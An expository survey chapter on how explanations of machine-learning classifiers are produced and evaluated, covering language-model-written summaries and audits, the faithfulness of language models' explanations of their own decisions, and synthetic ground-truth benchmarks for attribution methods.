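Encoder errors are harder to notice than a missing label. The identification codes that revealed the type of a scanned document took up a tiny part of the page, and an autoencoder that compresses the page into a hundred numbers might well blur them. If the predicted class changes as a result, the analyst at least knows that something was lost. But if other clues keep the class the same, the summary will describe those clues and omit the codes the classifier used as a shortcut.

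## Summaries written by language models

A weight of +0.14 for "income under 35,000" means little to most loan applicants. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write more of it, can produce a paragraph instead, in one of three ways. It can reword a list or rule from another method. It can use the classifier's outputs on many inputs to write its own account. Or it can be the classifier itself, as when a bank gives an application to a chatbot, asks whether to lend and then asks why. Errors enter at a different step in each case, though the resulting paragraphs may look alike.

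### Rewording an existing explanation

A reworded summary keeps any errors in the original and can add its own. For our applicant, "The bank refused you because of your low income" is a natural paraphrase, but it omits the size of the request, which counted nearly as much.

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that uses a language model only to interpret users' questions. A user types a question about a classifier for tabular data, and the language model translates it into a command in a small programming language, such as a request for the three most important features among people over 30. Ordinary software runs the command and puts the results into a prewritten template. The language model therefore can't invent a number in the answer, but it can mistranslate the question,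 in which case the user gets the answer to a different question.

Slack and colleagues tested translation accuracy on questions whose correct translations they knew. Their best translator, a version of the language model T5, produced exactly the right command for 64% of questions about credit, 66% about rearrest and 77% about diabetes. For questions that combined operations in ways it had not seen in training, accuracy was between 24% and 51%. T5 is tiny by current standards, so a newer model would probably do better. The software blocks commands that break the grammar, so a mistranslated question still runs and gets a plausible reply. The reply template repeats which group and feature the software used, so an attentive user can spot a mismatch.

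TalkToModel also selects which explanation to report. It computes five lists of important features, four using LIME with different kernel widths and one using KernelSHAP. It then adds a little random noise to the top-ranked features of each list and keeps the list whose top features change the prediction most. Even the best of the five may still be inaccurate. In a user study, 45 healthcare workers correctly answered 92% of the questions they attempted with TalkToModel and 66% with a dashboard of charts. But they were looking up results, such as whether glucose was more important than age for one patient, so the study could not detect a list that was wrong about the classifier.

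Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, let GPT-4 write the answers as well. Their tool, TalkToEBM, describes generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature to give the log-odds of the outcome, or ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. The software writes out each curve as a list of ranges and values. GPT-4 describes the curves one at a time, then condenses its descriptions into a summary of the whole model. The curves are the model itself, so there is no surrogate that could be unfaithful, and any false statement about the curves comes from GPT-4.

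One of the paper's examples contains such an error. When the user asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old with pneumonia, GPT-4 found the right value on the age curve, 0.29, converted it to a probability and answered 57.2%. Lengerich and colleagues call the answer correct. But 0.29 is only what age adds to the log-odds, and only the total log-odds, which also includes the model's constant and the contributions of the other features, can be converted to a patient's risk. If the average patient had a 10% risk of dying, adding 0.29 would raise it to 13%. GPT-4's method would give even patients under 50 a 39% chance of dying.

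In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) measured simpler mistakes. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly from the written-out curves and identified the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. It described 9 of 50 curves that change direction as steadily rising or falling, though most of them nearly were. The older GPT-3.5 read only 3 of the 75 values correctly.

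Bordt and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 was describing the curves or repeating information from its training data. In a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic, they swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 then wrote that being male raised the odds of survival and that this was counterintuitive. They consider their few examples far from conclusive.

Prior knowledge can also enter the text as a guess about the cause of a pattern. In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk of death fell at very high levels of creatinine, a marker of kidney trouble, and GPT-4 wrote that these patients might receive more aggressive treatment. The curve contains no information about treatment, so a reader has to separate this guess from the description of the model around it.

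### Inferring a rule from the classifier's outputs

Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023) trained a language model, MaNtLE, to work out a rule from about ten records and the classifier's predictions for them, and to write it as an if-then sentence. No large collection of classifiers with correct explanations exists for training, so they generated about 200,000 artificial tasks from known rules. The best version of MaNtLE writes candidate sentences for each feature and returns the one that agrees with the most predictions.

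Choosing the sentence this way makes it fit those ten records better than other records. The table gives averages over three datasets and four kinds of classifier. Each method could make at most 15 queries.

| Method | Agreement on the ten records | Agreement on new records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| Anchors | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| MaNtLE, best version | 72.2% | 55.4% |

Menon and colleagues emphasise the first column, where MaNtLE beats Anchors by 11% in relative terms, but Anchors did better on new records. The limit on queries also severely weakened LIME, which had one altered copy per record instead of its usual 5,000.

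MaNtLE's errors often involve combined conditions or numbers. In one artificial task, a record belonged to a class if two conditions both held, but MaNtLE's explanation included only one of them and added the word "definitely". In another, it gave a threshold as 1,020 instead of 1,014. MaNtLE seldom joins conditions with "and", so it would have difficulty describing an interaction like the one between "not" and "bad".

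### An audit with planted flaws

Newer language models can choose their own queries and analyse the results with code. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how well this works on models with known faults. Using 25 clinical inputs from the International Stroke Trial, they trained four kinds of model for each of two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. The kinds were logistic regression, explainable boosting machines (a type of additive model), gradient-boosted trees and neural networks. They then made three flawed copies of each of these eight models, with one planted flaw per copy:

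- **A subgroup with too low a risk.** The flaw subtracts 1.0 from the log-odds of 6% to 13% of patients, which turns a risk of 50% into 27%.
- **A reversed risk factor.** For example, drowsiness lowers the predicted risk instead of raising it.
- **An implausible step.** The log-odds jump or fall by 1.0 above an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could run calculations and get the audited model's log-odds for any inputs it chose, but could not inspect the model's internals. Its task was to write an explanation, a surrogate and a list of problems. The prompt included definitions of the three kinds of problem but no mention that any had been planted. Liu and Yang fixed the scoring rules before the first run, and a program applied them.

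Each surrogate was a sum of weighted inputs, products of two inputs, and hinge terms of the form β × max(x − k, 0), which are zero unless x exceeds k. On patients who joined the trial later, GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976 against the audited models' log-odds, compared with 0.959 for surrogates that an analyst fitted by least squares. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had a median of 128 terms and the analyst's had 42. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates fitted the neural networks worst, with an R² of 0.941. Giving it the weights of the two unflawed networks raised the R² for those networks only from 0.947 to 0.951.

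GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same model, in which the reversed factor had a weaker effect than any other factor Liu and Yang reversed. A script they wrote to find the flaws found all 24. The comparison favours the script, because they designed it around the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. But the prompt also told GPT-6 Astra what kinds of problem to look for, so the study doesn't show whether it would find other kinds, which is when a general auditor would be most useful.

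The audits also produced many other reports of problems, 1,089 of which a program could check against the models. For steps and subgroups, the check required an effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. Sixty percent of the checkable reports failed the check.

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present in the model, but under the threshold | 412 | 38% |
| True for some patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
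| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Liu and Yang defined the three groups of failures after seeing the results. Nearly all the reports in the second row describe small steps in tree-based models, whose predictions do move in steps. The median step was 0.15, which changes a risk of 50% by less than four percentage points, so most of these reports were true but unimportant.

The reports that the program could not find in the model are more worrying. They made up 9% of the reported steps, but 55% of the checkable claims that a model had the direction of a risk factor wrong. Only 22 of these claims passed the check, and at least 21 of those described the planted reversals.

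The order of the list helps when there is a large flaw to find. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But 21 of the 24 runs on the eight unflawed models also listed at least one problem. The first problem listed passed the check in six of those 21 runs, and in 11 it was not found in the model.

GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 relationships in the unflawed models that were not established medical knowledge. Only 11% of these relationships held in the later patients, compared with 6% of random pairs, so a summary can describe a model accurately and still be unreliable about patients.

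### From the whole model to one patient

These surrogates describe each model over all patients, but their form makes it easy to derive a local summary for one patient. Suppose a surrogate contains the terms 0.03 × age, 0.02 × max(age − 70, 0) and −0.01 × age × drowsy. For a drowsy patient aged 80, one more year adds 0.03 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.04 to the log-odds. For an alert patient aged 60, it adds 0.03. Every term can be simplified in this way, so 128 terms reduce to at most 25 numbers for one patient, one for each input.

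The R² of 0.976 is weak evidence for those 25 numbers. It measures agreement across all patients, and a surrogate can separate mild strokes from severe ones well while getting the effect of age wrong near a particular patient. Burger's surrogates did much worse near the centre of a neighbourhood than across all of it, and here the neighbourhood is the entire trial. To check the numbers for a particular patient, an analyst would have to query the model on altered copies of that patient and measure the surrogate's agreement with it on those copies.

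The method of testing carries over better. An analyst can plant a flaw that affects one patient's prediction and check whether a local summary reveals it, but the same flaw can be harder to see in a local summary. If the patient and every altered copy belong to the subgroup given too low a risk, all the outputs are 1.0 too low and the weights in a local list don't change. A summary around a patient aged 40 also doesn't show a step at age 69. Liu and Yang did not test how often GPT-6 Astra would find a flaw from one patient's neighbourhood.

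### Whether 128 terms are readable

A person can't take in 128 terms. Liu and Yang concede that such a surrogate is "not an account that a clinician reads at a glance" and describe it as something to test. With 25 inputs, there are about five terms for each. To learn the effect of age for a patient, a clinician would have to find every term that contains age and add up their values for that patient. The analyst's 42 terms are also hard to read.

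In terms of the general objective for local surrogates, GPT-6 Astra achieved a smaller error L than the analyst but a larger complexity Ω. The prompt let the model use as many terms as it needed, so the comparison does not control for description length. Nobody has measured how far the R² would fall with a limit of ten terms.

Each audit also included a brief prose explanation, which is what a clinician would read. The program scored only the structured part of the reply, so the R² applies to the formula and not to the explanation. A language model could write an accurate formula but summarise it badly, as GPT-4 did when it read the right value from the age curve but drew the wrong conclusion.

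### Language models explaining their own decisions

When the language model is the classifier, it can generate reasons for its decision without a separate calculation of what influenced that decision. Researchers can check these reasons by fixing the right answer beforehand, or by testing what the reasons imply about other inputs.

#### Decision weights known in advance

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could report the weights behind their choices, in a task where the researchers had set the correct weights. They invented 100 decision-makers, each of whom chose between two options of one kind, such as two flats, that differed in five attributes. Each decision-maker had random weights for the attributes and chose the option with the higher weighted sum. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each decision-maker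 without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and estimated the weights the models were actually using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state their weights.

The stated weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not seen the choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people like doesn't explain the result. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to state the right weights for half of the decision-makers, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained, and one of 0.74 leaves 45%.

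This case is easy in one respect because the rule is a weighted sum, so the same five weights describe it around every input. A model that weighed income differently for large and small requests would have to identify which weights applied to each application.

#### Contrasting cases

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven language models from 2024 and 2025 classify every possible record in three small tables, which mapped each model's decision boundary completely. They then asked the models how each record would have to change to change the decision. The proposed changes usually worked but were much larger than necessary. When o3 had to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it proposed the maximum value for every feature 46% of the time.

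When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, the models often made changes that were too small. On the income data, the share of changes that reversed the decision fell from 97% to 36%. Over all models and datasets, only 15% of the answers gave the smallest change that would work. The more capable models did not do clearly better. In a test with one of the models, rewording the classification question rarely made a failed answer succeed, so unstable decisions were not the main reason for the failures.

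#### Predicting answers to altered inputs

An explanation can also be useful without naming an exact boundary. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help to predict a model's other decisions. They gave 18 language models records from seven datasets, including medical and income data, and asked for a yes-or-no decision with an explanation. Five other models, the predictors, then had to guess the decision on a similar record, first without the explanation and then with it. The similar records came from the same dataset and differed in at most two features. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

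NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain, and each A is the predictors' accuracy. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so NSG is 0.3. NSG has the same form as Burger's Target-Model Skill, with the guess made without an explanation as the reference.

Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

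Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar before-and-after test in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, with both people and language models as predictors, and also got positive results. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this design to compare reworded feature attributions with models' explanations of their own behaviour.

An explanation can be helpful without drawing on a model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had made the same decision. The average NSG for each family of models had been between 30% and 36%, and it fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this drop as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other models' explanations still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, which suggests that most of it comes from reasons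 any capable model would find plausible. Such reasons are least likely to help when a classifier decides for a strange reason, which is when people most need an explanation.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) give another reason for caution. They re-examined experiments in which language models predicted labels derived from their own internal activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better, so the models could have succeeded without any access to their own workings. Singh and colleagues say Plunkett's experiment controlled well for this, but that the models in it may have been reporting stored facts about themselves instead of observing a decision as they made it.

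#### Editing the input and running it again

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) directly tests explanations of unexpected behaviour. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. An automated investigator renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which leaves the arithmetic unchanged. The error then occurred in 1 of 30 responses, showing that the original names had caused the error.

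They used thousands of such experiments to test three tools that read a model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools helped another language model predict which edits would change the behaviour. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

Training was more successful. Models trained to predict how edits would change their own behaviour also improved on new cases, though training them to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. As Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, these predictions are of little use by themselves, because anyone with access to the model can make the edit and run the model again. For example, if a chatbot's explanation for rejecting a loan application is the size of the request, the bank can lower the amount, keep the rest of the application the same and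 generate thirty new decisions.

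## Comparing summaries with a known right answer

An analyst can catch a false statement in a summary by editing an input and running the classifier again. Scoring the whole summary requires ground truth, an independent account of everything that drove the prediction, which nobody has for most classifiers. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, points out that if people could read the right answer off a black-box classifier, it would not be a black box and they would not need a summary of it. Fidelity is not a substitute for ground truth. Guidotti (2021), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, notes that a summary can lead to the same decision as the classifier and still differ from it in content.

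Researchers therefore build artificial cases in which they know the answer. The scores depend heavily on how they define it.

### Two kinds of right answer

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of ground truth: what determines the label in the data, and what the classifier responds to.

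Suppose that income alone determines whether applicants repay their loans, and that the average rent in a postcode closely follows its residents' incomes. A bank's classifier has learned to use only the rent, and it is accurate because rent is a good stand-in for income. Two analysts summarise its refusal of the same applicant.

| Summary | Right about repayment | Right about the classifier |
|---|---|---|
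| Low income raised the risk, and rent had no effect | Yes | No |
| Low rent raised the risk, and income had no effect | No | Yes |

If the applicant's income doubles and the postcode stays the same, the classifier's output doesn't change, so the applicant needs the second summary. A benchmark that takes its right answers from the data would mark that summary wrong. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) criticises earlier synthetic benchmarks for this reason.

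A classifier can also rely on a feature that has no relation to the label. For example, a speech detector might have two microphones, one that picks up the speaker and the hum of a fridge, and another that picks up only the hum. The detector subtracts the second signal from the first. The hum is equally loud whether or not anyone is talking, so the second microphone by itself is useless for predicting speech, but the detector would do worse without it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a benchmark that defines the right answer by the data, reports that explanation methods give importance to suppressors. This is an error under the benchmark's definition, but it can accurately describe the classifier.

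### Classifiers simple enough to read

A summary can be checked against a known right answer if the classifier is simple enough for people to see which features it uses. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, and limited each classifier to at most ten words for any one review. The words a classifier used for a review were the right answer. LIME listed ten words per review, and on average these included over 90% of the words the classifier used, for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews.

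A simpler method did much worse on the trees. It removes the most influential word, then the next, until the class changes. A tree might classify a review as positive if it contains "superb" or "gripping". When a review contains both, deleting either one doesn't change the prediction, so a method that tries one word at a time can miss both. LIME avoids this problem by deleting many words at once.

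Recall is the share of right answers that a list includes, and it doesn't detect many kinds of error. If the tree used four words to classify a review, a list of ten that contains all four has 100% recall, even if the other six are irrelevant. Reversing the sign of every weight or putting the most important word last wouldn't lower recall either.

In another, more demanding test, Ribeiro and colleagues declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. A simulated user had to reach the same verdict from the LIME list alone, by subtracting the weights of the untrustworthy features and checking whether the class changed. Weights with the wrong sign or size would often lead to wrong verdicts. LIME's lists gave more accurate verdicts than three alternatives did for all four kinds of classifier, including a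 random forest with 1,000 trees. The right answer came from editing the reviews and querying the classifier, so the classifier didn't have to be readable.

OpenXAI, a collection of datasets, models and scoring software, also uses logistic regressions and takes their weights as the right answer. It compares rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The plain gradient scored 1.000 on both a set of home-equity credit applications and the Adult census data. LIME scored 0.946 and 0.876 respectively, and SHAP scored 0.291 and 0.319.

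The gradient could hardly have scored anything else. If a logistic regression gives a probability p, its slope for feature j is

p (1 − p) w_j

where w_j is the feature's weight. The gradient is therefore the list of weights multiplied by a common factor. SHAP also takes account of the applicant's distance from the average, which can change the order. Suppose the weights are −2.0 for income and 0.5 for the size of the request, in standard deviations, and that an applicant is 0.1 above average on income and 2 above average on the request. Income has the larger weight, but it contributes only −0.2 to this applicant's log-odds, and the request contributes +1.0. A method that puts the request first is right about this applicant and loses marks in OpenXAI.

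Agarwal and colleagues also have a test that doesn't use the weights. They perturb each method's top-ranked features and measure how far the prediction moves. On the credit data it moved by 0.076 for the gradient and for LIME, and by 0.045 for SHAP. If the perturbations are about the same size for every feature, the features with the largest weights will move the prediction most. The test would then favour methods that rank those features highest, just as comparing with the weights does, so it wouldn't independently support the ranking of the methods.

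Akhavan Rahnama objects that a logistic regression's weights are the same for every input and so describe the classifier globally, and proposes using the weight times the applicant's value, w_j x_j, instead. This product is what each feature adds to the log-odds. If every column averages zero and the features are treated as independent, it is also the feature's Shapley value for the log-odds. The replacement therefore favours SHAP for much the same reason that OpenXAI's choice favours the gradient. The product also depends on where a column's zero is. If a bank records income as income minus 52,000 and adjusts the model's constant to match, every prediction stays the same, but the products for income change.

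### Classifiers written as formulas or rules

Guidotti generates classifiers directly instead of training them, so the reason for every decision is known by design. Some classifiers are rules, and others are polynomials that can include sines and cosines. For a polynomial, the right answer at an input x is the slope of the formula for each feature, calculated at the point on the decision boundary closest to x.

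This choice matters a lot when the boundary is curved. Suppose a classifier returns the positive class when x₂ is greater than x₁². The slopes of x₂ − x₁² are −2x₁ and 1. At the input (0.1, 2) they are −0.2 and 1, so the first feature hardly matters there. At the closest boundary point, about (1.24, 1.54), they are −2.48 and 1, so by the benchmark the first feature matters about two and a half times as much as the second. For the input (−0.1, 2), the closest boundary point is about (−1.24, 1.54) and the first slope is +2.48, so the right answers for two almost identical inputs give the first feature opposite signs.

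This definition works for a reader who wants to know about the boundary, and it suits methods that sample there. A method that describes how the output varies around x measures something else, as in the artificial Iris test. Piaggesi and colleagues used Guidotti's generators to compare ILLUME with LIME and SHAP. The definition may explain some of LIME's low scores there, but it doesn't explain why every method's scores fell so sharply as columns were added.

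Piaggesi and colleagues score a rule by comparing its thresholds with those of the true rule. A threshold that appears in both rules scores 1 / (1 + d²), where d is the distance between its two values, and a threshold that appears in only one scores 0. The rule's score is the average. If the true rule is "x₁ at most 0.5 and x₂ above 1" and the summary is "x₁ at most 1", the thresholds score 0.8 and 0, so the rule scores 0.4.

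Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that generated classifiers can test only methods that work from inputs and outputs. This includes LIME, LORE and Anchors but excludes methods that read a trained network's activations. *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations*, a guide to the teex software library for scoring explanations, describes how to produce a dataset labelled by a generated classifier, with a right answer for every record. A network trained on that data could be used to test activation-based methods, but the right answers would still be those of the generated classifier, and the network may have learned something else.

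### Data with a known distribution

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) presents XAI-Bench, which uses a trained model but artificial data. It draws features from a distribution with a chosen correlation, computes labels from them with a formula and trains a model on this data. It then computes the model's exact Shapley values and compares each explanation method's weights with them.

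The observational version of Shapley values can rarely be calculated exactly on real data. It requires the model's average output over all records that share some of x's values, for every possible set of features, and a real dataset has few or no records for most of these combinations. When the distribution is known, the average can be calculated with a formula. For example, if two standardised features have a correlation of 0.5, records with a value of 2 on one feature average 1 on the other.

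Agarwal and colleagues criticise benchmarks that take their right answers from the data, because a trained model may not follow them, and they include XAI-Bench in this criticism. It doesn't quite fit, because XAI-Bench computes its Shapley values from the trained model. But those values also depend on the data. Suppose a model returns the second of two features, and both are 2 for the input x. Knowing only the first feature raises the expected output from 0 to 1, but once the second is known, the first adds nothing. The first feature's observational Shapley value is the average of 1 and 0, so the benchmark's right answer gives 0.5 to a feature the model never uses and 1.5 to the other. The interventional version, which XAI-Bench also offers, gives 0 and 2.

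The main comparison used a neural network that predicts a number, trained on features with a correlation of 0.5. The first column of results gives the correlation with the exact Shapley values. The other columns give measures that don't require known right answers. Faithfulness compares the weights with the change in output when each feature in turn is replaced by its expected value. Monotonicity checks whether the effects of adding the features one by one are in the expected order. Infidelity measures the gap between the actual changes in output under random noise and those predicted from the weights, so lower is better.

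| Method | Exact Shapley values | Faithfulness | Monotonicity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.799 | 0.550 | 0.036 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.537 | 0.050 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 | 0.517 | 0.053 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.478 | 0.543 | 0.019 |
| L2X | −0.014 | 0.000 | 0.535 | 0.025 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.110 | 0.562 | 0.126 |
| Random weights | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.525 | 0.114 |

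SHAPR is a version of SHAP for correlated features, so it predictably came closest to Shapley values that take account of correlation. BreakDown, which picks features greedily by their effect on the output, was worst on the Shapley values and best on monotonicity. The monotonicity result means little, since random weights scored 0.525 and all the monotonicity scores fall within a range of 0.045. L2X had no correlation with the right answer but the second-best infidelity. It only selects features, so it is poorly suited to a comparison with positive and negative values.

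The measures disagreed again on an artificial copy of a wine dataset. SHAPR had a correlation of 0.945 with the exact Shapley values, the highest of any method. Another measure, remove-and-retrain, deletes the top-ranked features from the training data, trains a new model and records how much worse the new model performs. SHAPR scored 0.549 on this measure, below random weights at 0.698.

Liu and colleagues also varied the correlation. On linear data with independent features, most methods had a faithfulness above 0.9. At a correlation of 0.99, LIME's had fallen by as much as 90%. It would be easy to conclude that LIME can't handle correlated features, but the measure changes too. For a linear model, replacing feature j with the value expected from the others changes the output by

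w_j × (x_j − expected value of x_j)

When all the features are nearly identical, the difference in brackets is tiny for every feature, and which feature has the largest difference depends mostly on quirks of the particular input. A list that reproduced the model's weights perfectly could then score badly.

OpenXAI's data generator is designed so that a trained model uses the intended features. It draws records in well-separated clusters, with no correlation between features inside a cluster. In each cluster, a randomly selected set of features affects the label, and that set is the right answer for every record in the cluster. Agarwal and colleagues prove that any accurate model trained on such data will use the selected features.

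Akhavan Rahnama trained a neural network on data of this kind and found a counterexample. In one cluster, the horizontal coordinate was not supposed to matter, but the closest part of the network's decision boundary separated records by that coordinate. The benchmark's answer and this finding can both hold, for different neighbourhoods. Inside the cluster, moving a record sideways may have no effect on the output. Further out, the network must distinguish between clusters, and every coordinate can help with that. Specifying how far from x the benchmark's right answers apply would remove the disagreement.

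### Removing parts and querying the trained model

Right answers can also come from experiments on the trained classifier. FunnyBirds, an image collection from 2023, consists of computer-drawn birds assembled from parts such as a beak, wings, feet and a tail. Each part comes in several shapes and colours, and each of the 50 classes is a particular combination. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues give the rule for the importance of part j:

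g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

A program draws the birds, so it can remove a wing and show the exact background behind it. Some training pictures also lack parts, so a bird without a wing is not an unusual input for the classifier. Removing parts this way avoids the missingness bias that black patches can cause.

The rule measures what the classifier does, whatever it has learned, so the answer is valid even if the classifier is often wrong. But it removes one part at a time, as occlusion does, so for "not bad film" SHAP would score lower because its list differs from occlusion's. And if a bird's beak and tail are each enough to identify the class, removing either one barely changes the output, so the "right answer" is that neither matters.

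Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to three other kinds of data. For binary images, they turned the birds into white silhouettes on black. This left 47 classes, because some had differed only in colour. For time series, they traced the outline of each silhouette and recorded the distance from its centre to each point on the outline, giving a sequence of up to 1,251 numbers. To remove a part of a bird, they deleted it from the picture and traced the outline again. For tables, they used three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and measured a feature's importance as the change in output when its value dropped by one step.

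The main score, SIM, treats the summary and the right answer as shares that add up to 1:

SIM = Σ min(e_j, g_j)

Here e_j is the share that the summary assigns to component j, and g_j is the true share. A perfect summary scores 1, and one that assigns everything to components whose true share is zero scores 0.

On the time series, the best method was RISE, which covers random stretches of the input and averages the results. It scored 0.522, and LIME scored 0.442. KernelSHAP scored 0.007, probably in part because it treated each of the 1,251 steps as a separate feature. On the tables, the differences were large:

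| Method | SIM on tables |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 |
| LORE | 0.784 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.560 |

### A small step or a drop to zero

The gradient's 0.980 follows almost entirely from how the right answer is defined, which is the change in output when a feature changes by 0.01. For a smooth classifier, that change is about 0.01 times the gradient, and turning both into shares removes the factor of 0.01.

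LIME, KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had another task. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues set them to compare each value with zero, so their weights describe what the feature contributes in total, not what its last hundredth contributes. The classifier's training labels show how different the two can be. A record is positive if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

Each sine curve is steep near 0 and almost flat near 1. For a record with the values 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.664, so the record is positive. The table splits the effect on that sum in two ways.

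| Feature | Value | Share when each drops by 0.01 | Share when each drops to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 0.197 | 0.744 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.536 | 0.171 |
| x₃ | 0.3 | 0.268 | 0.085 |

The first feature accounts for most of the sum, but it is on the flat part of its curve, so a small drop in it barely changes the sum. A summary that reported the last column without error would have a SIM of 0.197 + 0.171 + 0.085 = 0.453. The trained network returns a probability rather than this sum, so its shares would differ, but LIME's 0.560 is clearly compatible with a good summary of something the benchmark didn't measure.

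Miró-Nicolau and colleagues present the small step as an advantage because it needs no outside reference value and never leaves the range of the training data. Both points are fair, and a step of 0.01 also keeps the definition very local. But a refused applicant who could raise their income by half would learn little from the effect of a change of 0.01, and the output of a bank's tree-based model might not change at all over such a small step.

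### How the metric reorders the methods

On the binary images, no method had a SIM above 0.38. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also used two other measures. AUC measures how well a method ranks the important parts of the picture above randomly chosen places, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one set of shares is from another, and lower is better.

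| Method | SIM | AUC | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

LIME is last on one measure and first on the other two. This can happen, for example, with a picture that has a wing, a tail and some background, all of equal size, whose true shares are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. One summary gives 0.5 to the wing and 0.5 to the tail, while a second gives 0.8 to the wing and 0.2 to the background. The second has the better SIM, at 0.8 against 0.7. But it ranks the background above the tail, which lowers its AUC, and it gives the tail nothing, which makes its KL very large. The first summary is better for finding out roughly which parts the classifier uses, and the second for finding out how much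 the wing matters.

LIME's results resemble those of the first summary. LIME and KernelSHAP both divided the pictures into segments that followed the bird's edges, so both could easily give the background no weight. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude from the low SIM scores that both methods still failed to divide the credit correctly among the parts. KernelSHAP's scores are hard to interpret, though, because it used only 25 altered copies of each picture, while LIME used 1,500.

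The methods also differed in consistency, which the averages don't show. DeepLIFT's SIM averaged 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.43 across pictures. The largest possible standard deviation for a score between 0 and 1 with that average is 0.49, so DeepLIFT must have been nearly right on some pictures and nearly useless on many others. LIME was fairly consistently mediocre, with a standard deviation of 0.16.

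Akhavan Rahnama argues that rank correlation may suit tables best, because people usually see the features sorted by importance, and that cosine similarity may suit text and images. However, rank correlation penalises swapping two adjacent features with weights of 0.31 and 0.30 as much as swapping two adjacent features with weights of 0.60 and 0.05. Akhavan Rahnama considers the best choice an open question. If a benchmark reports only one measure, the choice of measure partly determines which method scores best.

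### Evidence marked by people

Many evaluations get their right answers from people, who mark the words or image regions that justify a label, and researchers measure how much a summary overlaps with those marks. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, distinguishes this from tests on synthetic data, which can measure whether a summary is faithful to the classifier if the way the data were made allows only one reason for the label. Overlap with human marks measures plausibility, meaning whether the summary looks reasonable to a person. DFKI calls tests against human marks more common and less reliable, because a classifier may have learned accidental patterns that no person would mark.

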